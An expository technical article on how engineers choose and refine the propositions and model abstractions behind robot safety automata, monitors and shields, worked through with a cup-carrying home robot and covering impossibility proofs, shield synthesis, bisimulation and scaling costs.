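# Choosing which propositions a robot's safety automaton tracks, and how fine to make them

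## How a safety automaton sees the world through propositions

A safety automaton is a finite-state machine that checks a robot's behaviour against a rule while the robot runs. At each time step it reads a short description of the world and moves from one of its states to another. If the robot breaks the rule, the automaton enters a rejecting state. The description records whether each proposition on a list is true, such as "a person is near" or "the drawer is open". An engineer fixes the list in advance, and nothing off the list can affect the automaton. If the list is too short, the automaton can't distinguish some dangerous situations from harmless ones, but a long list makes the automaton, and the larger models that contain it, slow to build and check.

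Engineers use such automata in monitors and shields. A monitor records violations without changing the robot's actions. A shield combines the automaton with a model of the robot and blocks or replaces actions that could lead to a violation.

### From states of the world to letters

A predicate is a test on the state of the world, possibly with slots for objects. For example, near(x, y) holds when x and y are within some distance of each other. Filling the slots, as in near(robot, person), gives an atomic proposition, which is true or false at each moment. A rule's vocabulary, written AP, is the set of atomic propositions it can use. The labelling function maps each state of the world to the set of propositions true in it, and any proposition missing from that set counts as false.

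Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, illustrate this with a mobile robot on a floor of five rooms. They use eight propositions, one for each room and one each for the epoxy floor, the wifi range and the charger. A trip from the charger in the lab to the kitchen produces the sequence {lab, charger, wifi}, {lab, wifi}, {kitchen, wifi}. Each of these sets is a letter, and the sequence is a word. The set of all possible letters is the alphabet, written 2^AP because n propositions allow up to 2^n combinations of truth values. Eight propositions allow 256 letters, but the floor plan rules out most of them because the robot cannot be in two rooms, such as the kitchen and the lab, at once. The letters leave out the robot's exact position and speed, so two states with the same letter are interchangeable at that step of the word.

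Someone also has to decide when each proposition counts as true. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for robot arms doing simulated household tasks, defines "upright" as allowing a tilt of 45 degrees when the arm works among cluttered tableware, 30 degrees for jars and stacks, and 15 degrees for a container of liquid. "Spilled" becomes true when a container has lost more than 15% of its simulated particles, so a rule that forbids spilling still allows a cup to lose a tenth of its contents.

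### Reading a rule

Rules in this field usually take the form of linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds a few operators about time to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "if". Three of them are enough here:

- "Always A" requires A at every step.
- "Next A" requires A at the following step.
- "A until B" requires B at some step, and A at every step before it.

Safety rules use a weaker form of "A until B", which also accepts a run in which A always holds and B never happens. Peng and colleagues explain why with a rule that keeps a container on the table until its lid is on. A robot that did nothing would break this rule under the ordinary "until", because the lid never went on, but would satisfy it under the weaker form.

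In the technical sense, a rule is a safety rule if every violation has a bad prefix, a finite stretch of behaviour that no continuation can repair. "The level of the tank never falls below one litre" is a safety rule. So is "whenever the valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds", an example from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017). "The robot eventually delivers the cup" is not a safety rule, because a robot that has not yet delivered the cup could still do so later.

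Algorithms can translate any safety rule in LTL into a safety automaton. The automaton has a finite set of states Q, a starting state, an alphabet, a set F of safe states, and a transition function that maps the current state and a letter to the next state. A run satisfies the rule if it never leaves F.

The automaton's states serve as memory, which only some rules need. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of traffic lights where a highway crosses a farm road. One rule forbids green on both roads at once, which can be checked from the current lights alone. A second rule requires both lights to show red before green switches from one road to the other, so checking it also requires a record of earlier lights. The paper's automaton therefore has three safe states (highway green, farm road green, both red) and an error state.

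### A robot that carries cups

Suppose a home robot carries cups between the kitchen and the living room. An engineer might start with the vocabulary {holding_cup, near_person}, which has four letters, one for each combination of truth values. A finer vocabulary, {filled_hot, cooled, near_person, lidded}, has sixteen. filled_hot is true at the step when hot liquid goes into the cup, and cooled is true when the cup holds liquid that can no longer scald. near_person is true while somebody is within a metre or so of the cup, and lidded is true while the lid is on.

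The rule is that once the cup has hot liquid in it, the lid must be on whenever a person is near, until the liquid has cooled. With an arrow for "if … then", it reads:

always ( filled_hot → ( (near_person → lidded) weak-until cooled ) )

The automaton for this rule has three states, "not hot", "hot" and "violated". It starts in "not hot" and stays there until it reads a letter that contains filled_hot but not cooled. It then moves to "violated" if the letter also contains near_person but not lidded, as when the robot pours tea into an open cup beside somebody, and to "hot" otherwise. From "hot", any letter with cooled leads back to "not hot". A letter without cooled leads to "violated" if it contains near_person but not lidded, and otherwise leaves the automaton in "hot". No letter leads out of "violated".

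The following trip ends badly:

| Step | What happens | Letter, finer vocabulary | State afterwards | Letter, coarse vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The robot picks up an empty, open cup | { } | not hot | {holding_cup} |
| 2 | It passes a person | {near_person} | not hot | {holding_cup, near_person} |
| 3 | Alone in the kitchen, it fills the cup with tea | {filled_hot} | hot | {holding_cup} |
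| 4 | It puts the lid on | {lidded} | hot | {holding_cup} |
| 5 | It reaches a person on the sofa | {near_person, lidded} | hot | {holding_cup, near_person} |
| 6 | The lid comes off | {near_person} | violated | {holding_cup, near_person} |

Steps 2 and 6 have the same letter in the finer vocabulary, but their outcomes differ because the automaton was in a different state when it read each one. Memory can therefore make up for what a letter leaves out, provided some earlier letter carried the information. In the coarse vocabulary, no earlier letter did. The last column would be the same if the lid had stayed on at step 6, so an automaton over that vocabulary has to accept both trips or reject both. This observation generalises into a proof. An engineer who keeps the coarse vocabulary can either forbid the robot to carry any cup near anybody or allow it to carry open cups of hot tea near people.

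*SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark, requires that once a robot has grasped an object, the grasp stays stable until release. Like the cup automaton, its automaton has a waiting state, an active state and a violated state with no exit. Because there was no exit, the automaton could not register whether the robot had recovered after one bad grasp or fumbled again. Huang, Huynh and colleagues added a separate recovery condition that resets the monitor, which let them count repeated violations within one run without changing the propositions.

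### The rule's vocabulary and the model's cells

A monitor needs only the labelling function and the automaton, but a shield has to look ahead, so it also needs a model of what each action can lead to. Because a robot's physical state varies continuously, this model is usually a finite abstraction, which groups physical states into finitely many cells and records which cells each action can reach from each cell. In *Uppaal Coshy* (2025), a tool that synthesises shields, the cells form a rectangular grid, and the user sets their width along each dimension.

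The next step combines the abstraction with the automaton in a product whose states are pairs (s, q), where s is the robot's current cell and q is the automaton's state. An action changes s as the model allows, and the cell's letter updates q. A thousand cells and the three-state cup automaton produce at most three thousand pairs.

"Coarse" and "fine" can describe either of the engineer's two choices, the vocabulary or the cells. The vocabulary determines which distinctions the rule can express, while the cells determine how precisely the model can predict where an action leads. Tumova and colleagues note that the cells may be finer than the labels require, as long as all the states in one cell have the same letter.

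A water tank shows how much the number of labels can differ from the number of states. In the example of Alshiekh and colleagues, a controller opens and closes the inflow valve of a 100-litre tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. One to two litres flow in per second while the valve is open, and up to one litre per second flows out at any time. After each switch, the valve must keep its position for three seconds. The rule distinguishes only three water levels: below 1 litre, from 1 to 99, and above 99, but the product has 602 states. Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, model a version of the same tank with 101 states, one for each litre from 0 to 100, and only three labels: low, safe and high.

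The shield depends on the extra states. The one that Alshiekh and colleagues computed refuses to open the valve when the level is above 93. Opening it commits the tank to three seconds of inflow at up to two litres a second, possibly with no outflow, so a tank at 93 could reach 99, the last level within the limit. The threshold of 93 isn't in the rule but follows from the model's finer division of the water level. If all the levels from 1 to 99 were merged into one cell and the rule stayed the same, an open valve might cause an overflow from that cell and a closed one might let the tank run dry, so neither action would count as safe. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 review in *Communications of the ACM*, points out that no shield can be computed where no safe action exists.

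However, finer cells don't make up for missing propositions. Dividing the tank into millilitres would not let the rule depend on the water's temperature. Likewise, a model that tracks the distance between cup and person to the centimetre lets a shield determine when the robot has to brake, but the vocabulary {holding_cup, near_person} doesn't distinguish a full cup from an empty one, so the robot would brake just as hard for either.

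The choice of propositions constrains how the model is divided into cells. If the engineer adds *cooled* to the vocabulary, the model must include temperature and have a cell boundary at the scalding point, because a cell that straddles that point has no single correct letter. The alternative is to treat every straddling cell as unsafe, as *Uppaal Coshy* does by beginning its computation with the cells that lie wholly inside the safe region.

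### What a shield does with the product

Bloem and colleagues proposed shielding in 2015 for hardware circuits too complex to verify. A shield is a small component added to the circuit that corrects its output when it would break one of a few critical rules, and otherwise passes the output through. They required the shield to satisfy correctness and minimum interference. Two years later, Alshiekh and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. Their shield either gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces the agent's chosen action if it is unsafe.

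The computation treats everything outside the robot's control as an opponent in a game on the product. It starts with the set of violated states and repeatedly adds every state where the opponent can answer any robot action with a move into the set, until there are no more to add. The shield permits an action only if every possible outcome stays outside the final set. The running time grows in proportion to the size of the product.

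A shield is sound if its guarantee on the abstraction also holds for the physical system as modelled. This requires the abstraction to include every move the system can make. Including moves the system cannot make does not affect soundness, but it can create a spurious counterexample, which is a path to danger that exists only in the abstraction. The shield then blocks harmless actions and so becomes less permissive. Alshiekh and colleagues prove minimum interference relative to the abstraction. Their shield blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the abstraction could then cause a violation, and a coarser abstraction is consistent with more environments. The usual remedy is refinement, which splits a cell or adds a proposition to distinguish two situations that the engineer had treated alike.

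Some shields are inexact. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) approximate where actions lead by systematically sampling the system's behaviour, because exact analysis of such systems is intractable. Any move the samples miss leaves a gap in the guarantee. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the product of abstraction and automaton but guarantees only a limit on the probability of a violation.

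Even an exact shield depends on correct labels. According to the review in *Communications of the ACM*, a shield can keep a system out of every state marked "collision", but it cannot ensure that a vision system has classified an object correctly. If a faulty sensor sets "cooled" to true while the tea is still scalding, the cup automaton returns to "not hot" and the shield lets the robot serve the tea without a lid.

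### Kinds of evidence about the choice

Proofs can show that no automaton over a given vocabulary separates two situations, or how large an automaton may become. They cover every robot that fits the definitions, but they do not show how often the bad case arises in a kitchen. Synthesis experiments measure how many more states and how much more computing time a finer model needs, and how many more actions it permits. These measurements come from particular systems, often as small as the water tank. In predicate-learning experiments, a program selects or invents the propositions itself, and the results show whether it finds useful ones in the domains tested.

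Audits run monitors on the policies that control robots, in simulation or on hardware, and count the violations. A monitor can detect only violations that its propositions can express, so a low count may mean that the robot rarely behaves unsafely or that the monitor tracks too few propositions. Accident reports can show exactly which propositions were missing, but they come after the harm and seldom record how many earlier trips went well without them.

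## What proofs show about vocabularies that are too coarse

If two histories of the robot and its surroundings produce the same letters in the same order, an automaton has to treat them alike, even if someone gets burned in only one of them. The proof is short and applies to every automaton over the vocabulary, however many states it has.

### Two histories with the same letters

Let g be a harmless history and h a harmful one, and suppose that the labelling function maps both to the word w₁w₂…wₙ. The automaton starts in state q₀ for both histories, and its transition function determines each later state qᵢ only from qᵢ₋₁ and wᵢ. Therefore, g and h lead to the same state at every step. If the automaton has entered its rejecting state by step n, it has raised a false alarm on g. Otherwise, it has missed the harm in h.

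The cup-carrying robot can produce such a pair in the coarse vocabulary {holding_cup, near_person}:

| Step | Harmless trip | Harmful trip | Letter in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The robot picks up an open cup | The robot picks up an open cup | {holding_cup} |
| 2 | It fills the cup with cold water | It fills the cup with hot tea | {holding_cup} |
| 3 | It reaches a person on the sofa | It reaches a person on the sofa | {holding_cup, near_person} |
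| 4 | The cup tips and wets a sleeve | The cup tips and scalds an arm | {holding_cup, near_person} |

A monitor with unlimited memory does no better, because the argument doesn't depend on the number of states. Deciding partly at random doesn't help either. If the monitor raises an alarm on this word with probability p, it gives a false alarm on the water with probability p and misses the tea with probability 1 − p, so the two error rates add up to 1 whatever p is.

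As with the water tank, smaller cells don't help here. If the engineer divides each one-metre square of floor into ten thousand squares one centimetre wide, every small square has the same letter as the large one, and both trips still produce the word in the table. Adding the liquid's temperature to the model doesn't help either if the rule stays the same, because the automaton never receives the temperature.

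The proof works only if the two words match at every step. Adding filled_hot to the vocabulary separates the trips at step 2, and the automaton's state can preserve that difference until the robot reaches the sofa. A proxy such as at_kettle might also work, even though it isn't about temperature, if the robot can get hot liquid only from the kettle. The proof also matters only if both histories can happen. If a robot carries nothing but scalding tea in open cups, a ban on carrying cups near people doesn't block any harmless trips.

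The same reasoning gives a test for deleting a proposition. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, describes an observer who can see only some of the propositions. The observer's view of a word is what remains after erasing the other propositions from each letter, so {p}{p, e}{r} becomes {p}{p}{r} for an observer who cannot see e. The observer cannot tell two executions apart if their words are equal after this erasure. An engineer can therefore drop e from a rule's vocabulary without loss exactly when erasing it never makes a possible violating word equal to a possible satisfying word.

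### When the rule lacks the distinction

With the coarse vocabulary, the engineer must either leave a hazard hidden or ban harmless acts. Supervisory control, a branch of control theory older than shielding, has an exact condition for when a controller can avoid that choice. It describes a system by strings of events. A supervisor tries to keep the system within a specification by disabling events, but it can't disable every event and may not observe every event. *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (2026) restates the result that a supervisor can achieve exactly the specified behaviour if and only if the specification is controllable and observable.

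A specification is "controllable" if it never requires the supervisor to block an event that the supervisor can't block. It is "observable" if it never requires the supervisor to block an event after one string of events but allow it after another string that looks the same to the supervisor. The specification "Hand over an open cup of cold water but never one of hot tea" is not observable if the supervisor can't observe what went into the cup.

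*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) proves a related limit on any procedure that decides during operation which actions to allow. If two hypotheses about the world predict the same observations, no such procedure can be both highly reliable and highly useful, however many observations it collects. If the observations differ slightly, as with a very noisy thermometer, the limit loosens only in proportion to the difference.

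The theorem leaves two ways to operate safely. The engineer can exclude the dangerous hypothesis in advance, for instance by making sure the robot can never reach the kettle. Or the robot can restrict itself to actions that are acceptable under both hypotheses, such as bringing people only lidded cups. The robot still can't tell what is in the cup in either case, and both remedies have drawbacks for the household. The first means giving up hot drinks, and the second means putting lids even on cold drinks.

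There may also be no best compromise. One safe supervisor could forbid hot drinks but let the robot hand over open cups, while another could do the reverse. A supervisor that allowed both would be unsafe, because the robot could hand over open cups of hot tea. According to *Supervisor Localization for Large-Scale Discrete-Event Systems under Partial Observation* (2017), a specification that isn't observable usually has no single largest observable part. Somebody therefore has to decide which freedom the robot loses.

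### When only the model's cells lack the distinction

Suppose the rule has every proposition it needs and only the model is coarse. The robot is holding an open cup of scalding tea, near_person becomes true at one metre, and one cell of the model covers all distances from one to four metres. From some states in that cell, a step forward brings the cup within a metre of the person. The shield therefore blocks a step forward from anywhere in the cell, even when the person is almost four metres away, so the robot wastes time but doesn't burn anyone.

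Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation*, set out the computation behind this behaviour. They start with a set φ of safe physical states and a partition of the state space into cells. They write C →ₐ D if at least one state in cell C can reach at least one state in cell D under action a. This over-approximates the robot's possible moves, because the arrow applies to the whole of C even if only one corner of C leads to D. The safe cells are then the largest set that satisfies

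Safe = { C ⊆ φ : for some action a, every D with C →ₐ D is in Safe }

The set appears on both sides of the equation, and a set that satisfies such an equation is called a fixpoint. The definition uses the largest fixpoint because the empty set is also one. The algorithm finds the largest by solving the shield's game on the cells, or on the product if the rule needs memory. The cells it never marks as unsafe make up this fixpoint.

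In a safe cell, the shield permits every action whose successors are all safe. By a lemma, if a strategy is safe over cells, then the physical robot stays safe when it looks up its current cell and takes any action the strategy permits there. Suppose the robot is in a state s in a safe cell C and takes a permitted action a. The next state s′ lies in some cell D, so C →ₐ D holds. D is therefore a safe cell, and s′ lies inside φ. The same reasoning applies to every later step.

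A robot may have a safe strategy over its physical states even when none exists over the cells. One reason is that all states in a cell must share the same permitted actions. Another is that the abstraction can create spurious counterexamples by joining pieces of different journeys. For example, it may join a move from cell C into cell D with a move to an obstacle that starts from a different state in D.

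In an extreme example from the 2024 paper, a point circles the centre of a square four units wide, with a disc-shaped obstacle in the middle. Its distance from the centre never changes, so if it starts outside the disc, it stays outside. A grid divides the square into sixteen equal cells. The algorithm first marks every cell that touches the disc as unsafe. It then marks the neighbouring cells, because some states in them move into a marked cell, even though they land outside the disc. The marking spreads until no safe cell is left, although almost every starting point on the square is safe.

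Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues repair this by changing the shape of the cells, without making them smaller. They describe the point by its angle and distance from the centre instead of its horizontal and vertical position. The cell boundaries then follow the circular motion, so no path leads from an unmarked cell to a marked one, and the algorithm marks no further cells.

Smaller cells can also help, and they never hurt if each one lies inside an old cell and the algorithm computes the moves exactly. Any arrow between two small cells was already an arrow between the large cells that contained them. An action that was safe in a large cell is therefore still safe in each of its parts, so splitting can add permitted actions but never remove them. *Uppaal Coshy* shows the effect of larger cells with a player who has to keep hitting a ball so that it never comes to rest. In this example,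 a coarser grid for the ball's height and speed makes the shield less permissive or leaves it with no safe action anywhere.

It is harder to prove that splitting eventually finds a strategy whenever one exists. Liu (2019), in *Robust Decidability of Sampled-Data Control of Nonlinear Systems with Temporal Logic Specifications*, points out that most abstractions of nonlinear systems are sound but not complete, so an engineer might keep refining the grid without ever learning whether a strategy exists. He proves that a fine enough grid settles the question up to a margin. The engineer picks two disturbance levels, and the procedure either constructs a strategy that satisfies the rule under the smaller one or establishes that no strategy satisfies a slightly stricter version of the rule under the larger one. In the stricter version, a proposition counts as true at a point only if it is true everywhere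 within a small distance ε of that point.

The result covers a wide range of robots. It requires bounded sets of states and control inputs, and dynamics that don't change abruptly from one state to the next. But the engineer supplies the propositions and the labelling function at the start, and the procedure refines only the grid. If the labelling function gives tea and water the same label, the procedure may well find a strategy, but that strategy will treat them alike.

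### When the model leaves out moves

The lemma holds only if the model contains every move the robot can make. A shield computed from a model that omits some moves may be unsound, and it can also look more permissive than a correct one because it has fewer moves to forbid.

Dropping a variable from the grid can make the shield forbid safe moves. Suppose a model of the cup robot includes how full the cup is, because a full cup spills when the robot brakes hard. To save memory, the engineer can omit this variable from the grid by letting each cell stand for every possible fill level and including the moves for all of them. The shield remains sound, but it now forbids hard braking even when the cup is empty.

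*Uppaal Coshy* finds the moves from a cell by running simulations, and a simulation needs a value for every variable. The tool gives each omitted variable its value from the model's initial state. If the cup is empty in that state, the tool simulates only empty cups, and the resulting shield could let the robot brake hard with a full one. The developers warn that omitting a variable can change the system's behaviour and may lead to an unsound shield. Their rule of thumb is to omit a variable only if it always has the same value when the controller acts, or if it merely tracks performance. In the ball example, a clock that is always zero when the player chooses an action meets the first condition, and a counter of the player's hits meets the second.

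Sampling can also miss moves. The 2023 method of Brorholt and colleagues, which *Uppaal Coshy* implements, samples evenly spaced points in each cell. The paper describes a strategy computed this way as "not necessarily safe". In an experiment with the bouncing ball, the researchers found a run in which the shield failed when they used two sample points per dimension. With four on the same grid, they found no failure in a million runs with a player who chose actions at random. That is strong statistical evidence that the second shield is safe, but the lemma doesn't cover it.

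The comparison tool, JuliaReach, over-approximates the moves. With a coarse time step, it classified the ball's starting state as unsafe, so it produced no usable shield. With a finer step, it produced one that is safe by construction. An engineer notices when an over-approximation is too crude, because the shield is overcautious or there is none at all. A missing move has no such visible effect, so the engineer has to test for it.

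A third source of missing moves is the boundary of the model. *Uppaal Coshy* needs a bounded state space, and the ball may move fast enough to leave it. By default, the tool reports an error if a simulation leaves the bounds. The user can instead declare all states outside them unsafe or safe. Declaring them safe gives a more permissive shield, but the guarantee then depends on the user being right about states that the model doesn't contain.

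### Partitions that lose nothing

Some partitions are neither overcautious nor unsound. Two states are bisimilar if they have the same letter and, whenever either can move to some state, the other can make the same kind of move to a state bisimilar to that one. *Hybrid Automata and Bisimulations* (Casagrande, 2010) surveys the consequences, including that bisimilar states satisfy exactly the same formulas of CTL*, a temporal logic that includes LTL. An engineer can therefore merge bisimilar states without losing anything that a rule over the tracked propositions could express. For example, if the colour of a cup affects neither the letters nor the robot's moves, two states that differ only in that colour are bisimilar.

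A finite partition of this sort always exists for a few kinds of system. The simplest are timed automata, whose only continuous variables are clocks. The water tank's rule that a valve must keep its position for three seconds needs one clock, which restarts each time the valve switches. Casagrande's construction sorts the clock's readings into eight groups: exactly 0, 1, 2 and 3 seconds, the three intervals between them, and everything above 3. If there are several clocks, the groups also depend on which one will reach its next whole second first.

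Most robots fall outside these kinds. For example, suppose a ball rolls off a dome so that its distance from the top doubles every second, and the only proposition is within_4m, checked once a second. If the ball is between 2 and 4 metres from the top, the proposition will be false at the next check. From between 1 and 2 metres it takes two checks, from between half a metre and 1 metre it takes three, and so on towards the top. Balls in different bands are not bisimilar, because the proposition becomes false at different times. There are infinitely many bands, so any finite partition must group together some states that are not bisimilar. A coarser partition may still be enough for a particular rule. For "always within_4m", it is enough to know whether the ball is exactly at the top, because from anywhere else it will eventually break the rule.

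The standard algorithm for finding bisimilar states groups states by letter, then splits any group in which some states can reach another group and others can't. On the dome, the splitting would never end. *Finite Bisimulations for Switched Linear Systems* (2012) notes that the algorithm does not terminate in general. *Model Checking Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillators* (2015) explains that this happens in hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden switches between modes, because the set of reachable states may cut through the same group infinitely often.

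*Discrete abstractions of hybrid systems* (Alur, Henzinger and colleagues, 2000) divides the known exceptions into two families. The first, which includes timed automata, restricts the continuous motion. The second restricts the switches. Its motion can be more complicated, but the discrete and continuous parts have to be completely decoupled, as *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (2012) explains. A robot arm that closes its gripper and carries on from the same position would not qualify, since its position after the switch depends on its position before.

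The choice of propositions can determine whether a lossless partition exists. *Finite Bisimulations of Controllable Linear Systems* (2003) proves that one exists, and that an algorithm can compute it, for discrete-time linear systems that satisfy a general controllability condition, provided the propositions describe regions from a particular family of sets that fits the system's dynamics. An engineer with some freedom over where "near" begins might therefore choose a boundary that keeps the region in that family, as long as it still marks the danger.

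### What a probabilistic shield requires of its abstraction

The shield in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* limits the probability of a violation, and its conditions on merging states resemble bisimulation. For each state and action, the model contains a set of possible probability distributions over the next state, because the engineer may know the probabilities only roughly. An abstraction may merge two states only if:

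- they have the same letter and the same available actions, and
- each action gives both states the same set of possible distributions over the merged states.

If these conditions and a further technical one all hold, the shield is sound. The probability of breaking the rule then stays below the chosen limit whatever policy the robot follows within the shield, even for the worst distributions in the sets.

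These conditions are stricter than those for the grid shields. When two states in a grid cell behave differently, the grid algorithm includes the moves of both and accepts some overcaution. Here the two states must have identical sets of distributions. An ordinary grid over a robot's workspace would usually fail this test, because even positions a millimetre apart seldom match exactly, while a vocabulary that merely leaves out the colour of the cup would pass.

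The paper also proves that the shield is close to optimal, meaning that a robot using it can earn nearly as much reward as the best safe policy. This proof needs an extra assumption, conditional determinism, which says that each sequence of merged states and actions corresponds to only one possible sequence of original states. Without it, the best safe policy might act differently in two states that the abstraction has merged, and the shield might be unable to certify that policy as safe. The assumption holds automatically if the abstraction merges nothing. An engineer who merges states may therefore keep the safety guarantee but lose the guarantee of near-optimality.

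### Whether the propositions cover the hazards

All these theorems take the propositions, the labelling function and the rule as given, so they don't show whether the propositions cover the real hazards. Suppose the engineer keeps the vocabulary {holding_cup, near_person} and a model in which the robot moves the same way whatever the cup contains. A state with hot tea and the same state with cold water have the same letter, the same available actions and the same distributions over next states. They are therefore bisimilar, and merging them meets both conditions in the list above. If the rule permits cups near people, the shield can be provably sound and still let the robot carry an open cup of scalding tea near a person.

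An engineer can check a vocabulary against a richer model that includes burns as events. The check runs two copies of the model side by side and searches for two histories that produce the same sequence of letters even though only one contains a burn. If the model is finite, the search always ends, because there are finitely many pairs of states to check (at most a million for a model with a thousand states). If the search finds no such histories, the vocabulary is fine enough for burns as the richer model describes them. Someone still has to build that model, and the result doesn't cover hazards that the model also omits, such as a child pulling on the robot's arm.

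## How automata and products grow as propositions are added

The obvious remedy for a vocabulary that misses a hazard is to add a proposition. The price depends on which of four quantities the new proposition enlarges:

- The alphabet has up to 2^n letters for n propositions, so each addition can double it.
- The automaton's number of states depends on the rule. In the worst case it grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.
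- The model's number of states depends on how many situations it keeps apart. Each state needs a single letter, so a new proposition can force the model to split states.
- The product has at most as many states as the model's total multiplied by the automaton's.

Suppose the engineer adds lamp_on to the cup robot's vocabulary, and the rule never mentions it. The alphabet doubles, but the minimal automaton (the smallest one that accepts the same words) keeps its three states, because adding lamp_on to a letter never changes the next state. If the lamp can be on or off in any situation, though, the model needs two copies of every existing state. The product then doubles too, and computing the shield involves solving the same problem twice. As with the colour of the cup, the engineer can safely leave the lamp out of the model if it doesn't affect how the robot moves.

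### The cup robot on 400 floor positions

Suppose the model divides the floor into 400 positions, and the robot's position doesn't determine any of the propositions. For example, near_person can be true or false at any position because people walk around. With the coarse vocabulary, the engineer can only ban cups near people, which takes a two-state automaton. With the finer vocabulary, the engineer uses the three-state automaton.

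| Vocabulary | Letters | Model states | Automaton states | Product states, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| holding_cup, near_person | 4 | 1,600 | 2 | 3,200 |
| filled_hot, cooled, near_person, lidded | 16 | 6,400 | 3 | 19,200 |
| The same four and six that the rule never mentions | 1,024 | 409,600 | 3 | 1,228,800 |

All the growth in the last row comes from the model. A computer can easily handle a million states, but ten more propositions of the same kind would raise the maximum to about 1.26 billion. A proposition such as in_kitchen adds no states, because its value is fixed at each of the 400 positions.

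The robot can reach far fewer states than these limits allow, partly because the letter the automaton has just read restricts its possible states. After a letter with cooled, for instance, it can't be in "hot". Under its transitions, "not hot" can follow twelve of the sixteen letters and "hot" only six. The shield can also merge all the pairs that contain "violated", since no letter leads out of that state. That leaves at most 400 × 18 + 1 = 7,201 states. If the only kettle stands at one position, filled_hot is false everywhere else, and the other 399 positions allow 11 pairs each instead of 18. The total falls to 4,408, less than a quarter of 19,200. A program benefits from this only if it starts from the robot's initial state and adds states as it reaches them, instead of listing every combination first.

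### How large the automaton can get

The doubly exponential bound applies to LTLf, a version of LTL for runs that end, and comes from two translation steps. The first step can turn the formula into a nondeterministic automaton, which may have several possible next states for the same letter. Its states correspond to sets of subformulas that the rest of the run must satisfy, and the number of such sets is exponential in the formula's length. A monitor needs a single next state, so the second step builds a deterministic automaton whose states are sets of the first automaton's states, which adds another exponential. For a formula with ten parts, the bound 2^(2^10) has 309 digits.

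*On the Power of Automata Minimization in Reactive Synthesis* (Zhu, Tabajara and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier evidence that doubly exponential growth tends not to occur in practice, and its own experiments point the same way. They used automata that read each run backwards, for which the bound is only singly exponential. If the second exponential were common, the backward automata should usually have been much smaller than the forward ones, but they were often about as large, or larger. The singly exponential bound also covers rules that refer only to the past, such as "the cup has cooled since somebody last filled it", but these results suggest that rewriting a rule in that form may not shrink its automaton.

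An automaton grows with the amount of history it has to record, which may depend little on the number of propositions. The rule "a person is near only if the lid is on" needs two states, and it still needs two if a third condition is checked at the same moment. But if a robot carries several cups, each with its own four propositions, the automaton has to record which cups are hot. A single automaton for two cups has four states for the combinations of hot and not hot, plus a "violated" state. For ten cups it has 1,025 states, although the engineer can avoid this by giving each cup its own automaton.

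### Formulas and diagrams in place of tables

The simplest way to store an automaton is a table with one row for each pair of state and letter. The cup automaton needs 48 rows, and 3,072 after the engineer adds the six irrelevant propositions. But many letters lead from a given state to the same next state, so a program can store a formula for each transition instead. For example, the formula "cooled" covers all eight letters that lead from "hot" to "not hot".

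Programs often store such formulas as binary decision diagrams, which are branching charts of yes-or-no tests. The diagram for "hot" first tests cooled. If cooled is true, the diagram ends at "not hot". Otherwise it tests near_person. If near_person is false, the diagram ends at "hot", and if it is true, a test of lidded decides between "hot" and "violated". These three tests cover all sixteen letters, and they would still be enough if added propositions raised the number of letters to 1,024.

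This representation is called semi-symbolic because it still lists the automaton's states one by one. A fully symbolic representation also numbers the states in binary and treats the digits as extra propositions. 1,228,800 states need 21 binary digits. One formula per digit then describes the next state, and a program can solve the shield's game by operating on formulas that stand for whole sets of states.

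How much this saves depends on the structure of the formulas. Zhu and colleagues tried a translation that encoded states in binary before removing the unreachable ones. The resulting formulas were much less efficient to work with, and finding the reachable states afterwards narrowed the search without making the representation smaller.

### How far synthesis tools get

In an early experiment, Zhu, Tabajara and colleagues (2017, *Symbolic LTLf Synthesis*) directly measured the effect of adding propositions. They wrote two programs that find a strategy for satisfying a formula whatever the environment does. One stored the automaton explicitly, and the other, Syft, stored it symbolically. Each test formula joined five small rules drawn at random from a collection of 100 and contained between about 10 and 60 propositions.

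Syft and the explicit program both solved almost every case with few propositions. The explicit program's success rate dropped sharply at 30 propositions, while Syft could handle more than 40. Above 50, both usually failed before reaching the game because MONA, the tool that built their automata, couldn't finish. In a separate test of automaton construction, the cases that missed the two-minute limit ran out of memory, so more time didn't help.

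These figures are for five random rules, so they aren't a general limit on vocabulary size. As the number of propositions rose, the five rules probably had fewer of them in common, so the combined automaton had to track five nearly independent histories. A vocabulary of 60 propositions with one simple rule would be much easier to handle.

Zhu and colleagues suggested in 2017 that a program might solve the game while still building the automaton, and current tools do this. *On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* (2026) describes ltlfsynt, a program that stores transitions in decision diagrams whose end points are the next states. The paper extends ltlfsynt to robots that can't observe every proposition, and the extended version creates states only when the search reaches them. LydiaSyft+, the prototype in *Emerson-Lei and Manna-Pnueli Games for LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Synthesis* (2025),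 forms the product of several automata while solving the game. *Fast Obligation Translation and Synthesis* (2026) speeds up the translation for a class of formulas that includes safety rules, and solves the game on the diagram without writing out an explicit automaton.

*Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) tests four methods on 1,145 problems from the field's synthesis competition, with a limit of five minutes per problem. Each method solves between 1,005 and 1,060 of them, and only 30 problems time out during automaton construction. Construction was the main obstacle in 2017 but now causes a minority of the failures. The competition problems differ in much besides their number of propositions, so these results can't be used to update the old threshold of 40 to 50.

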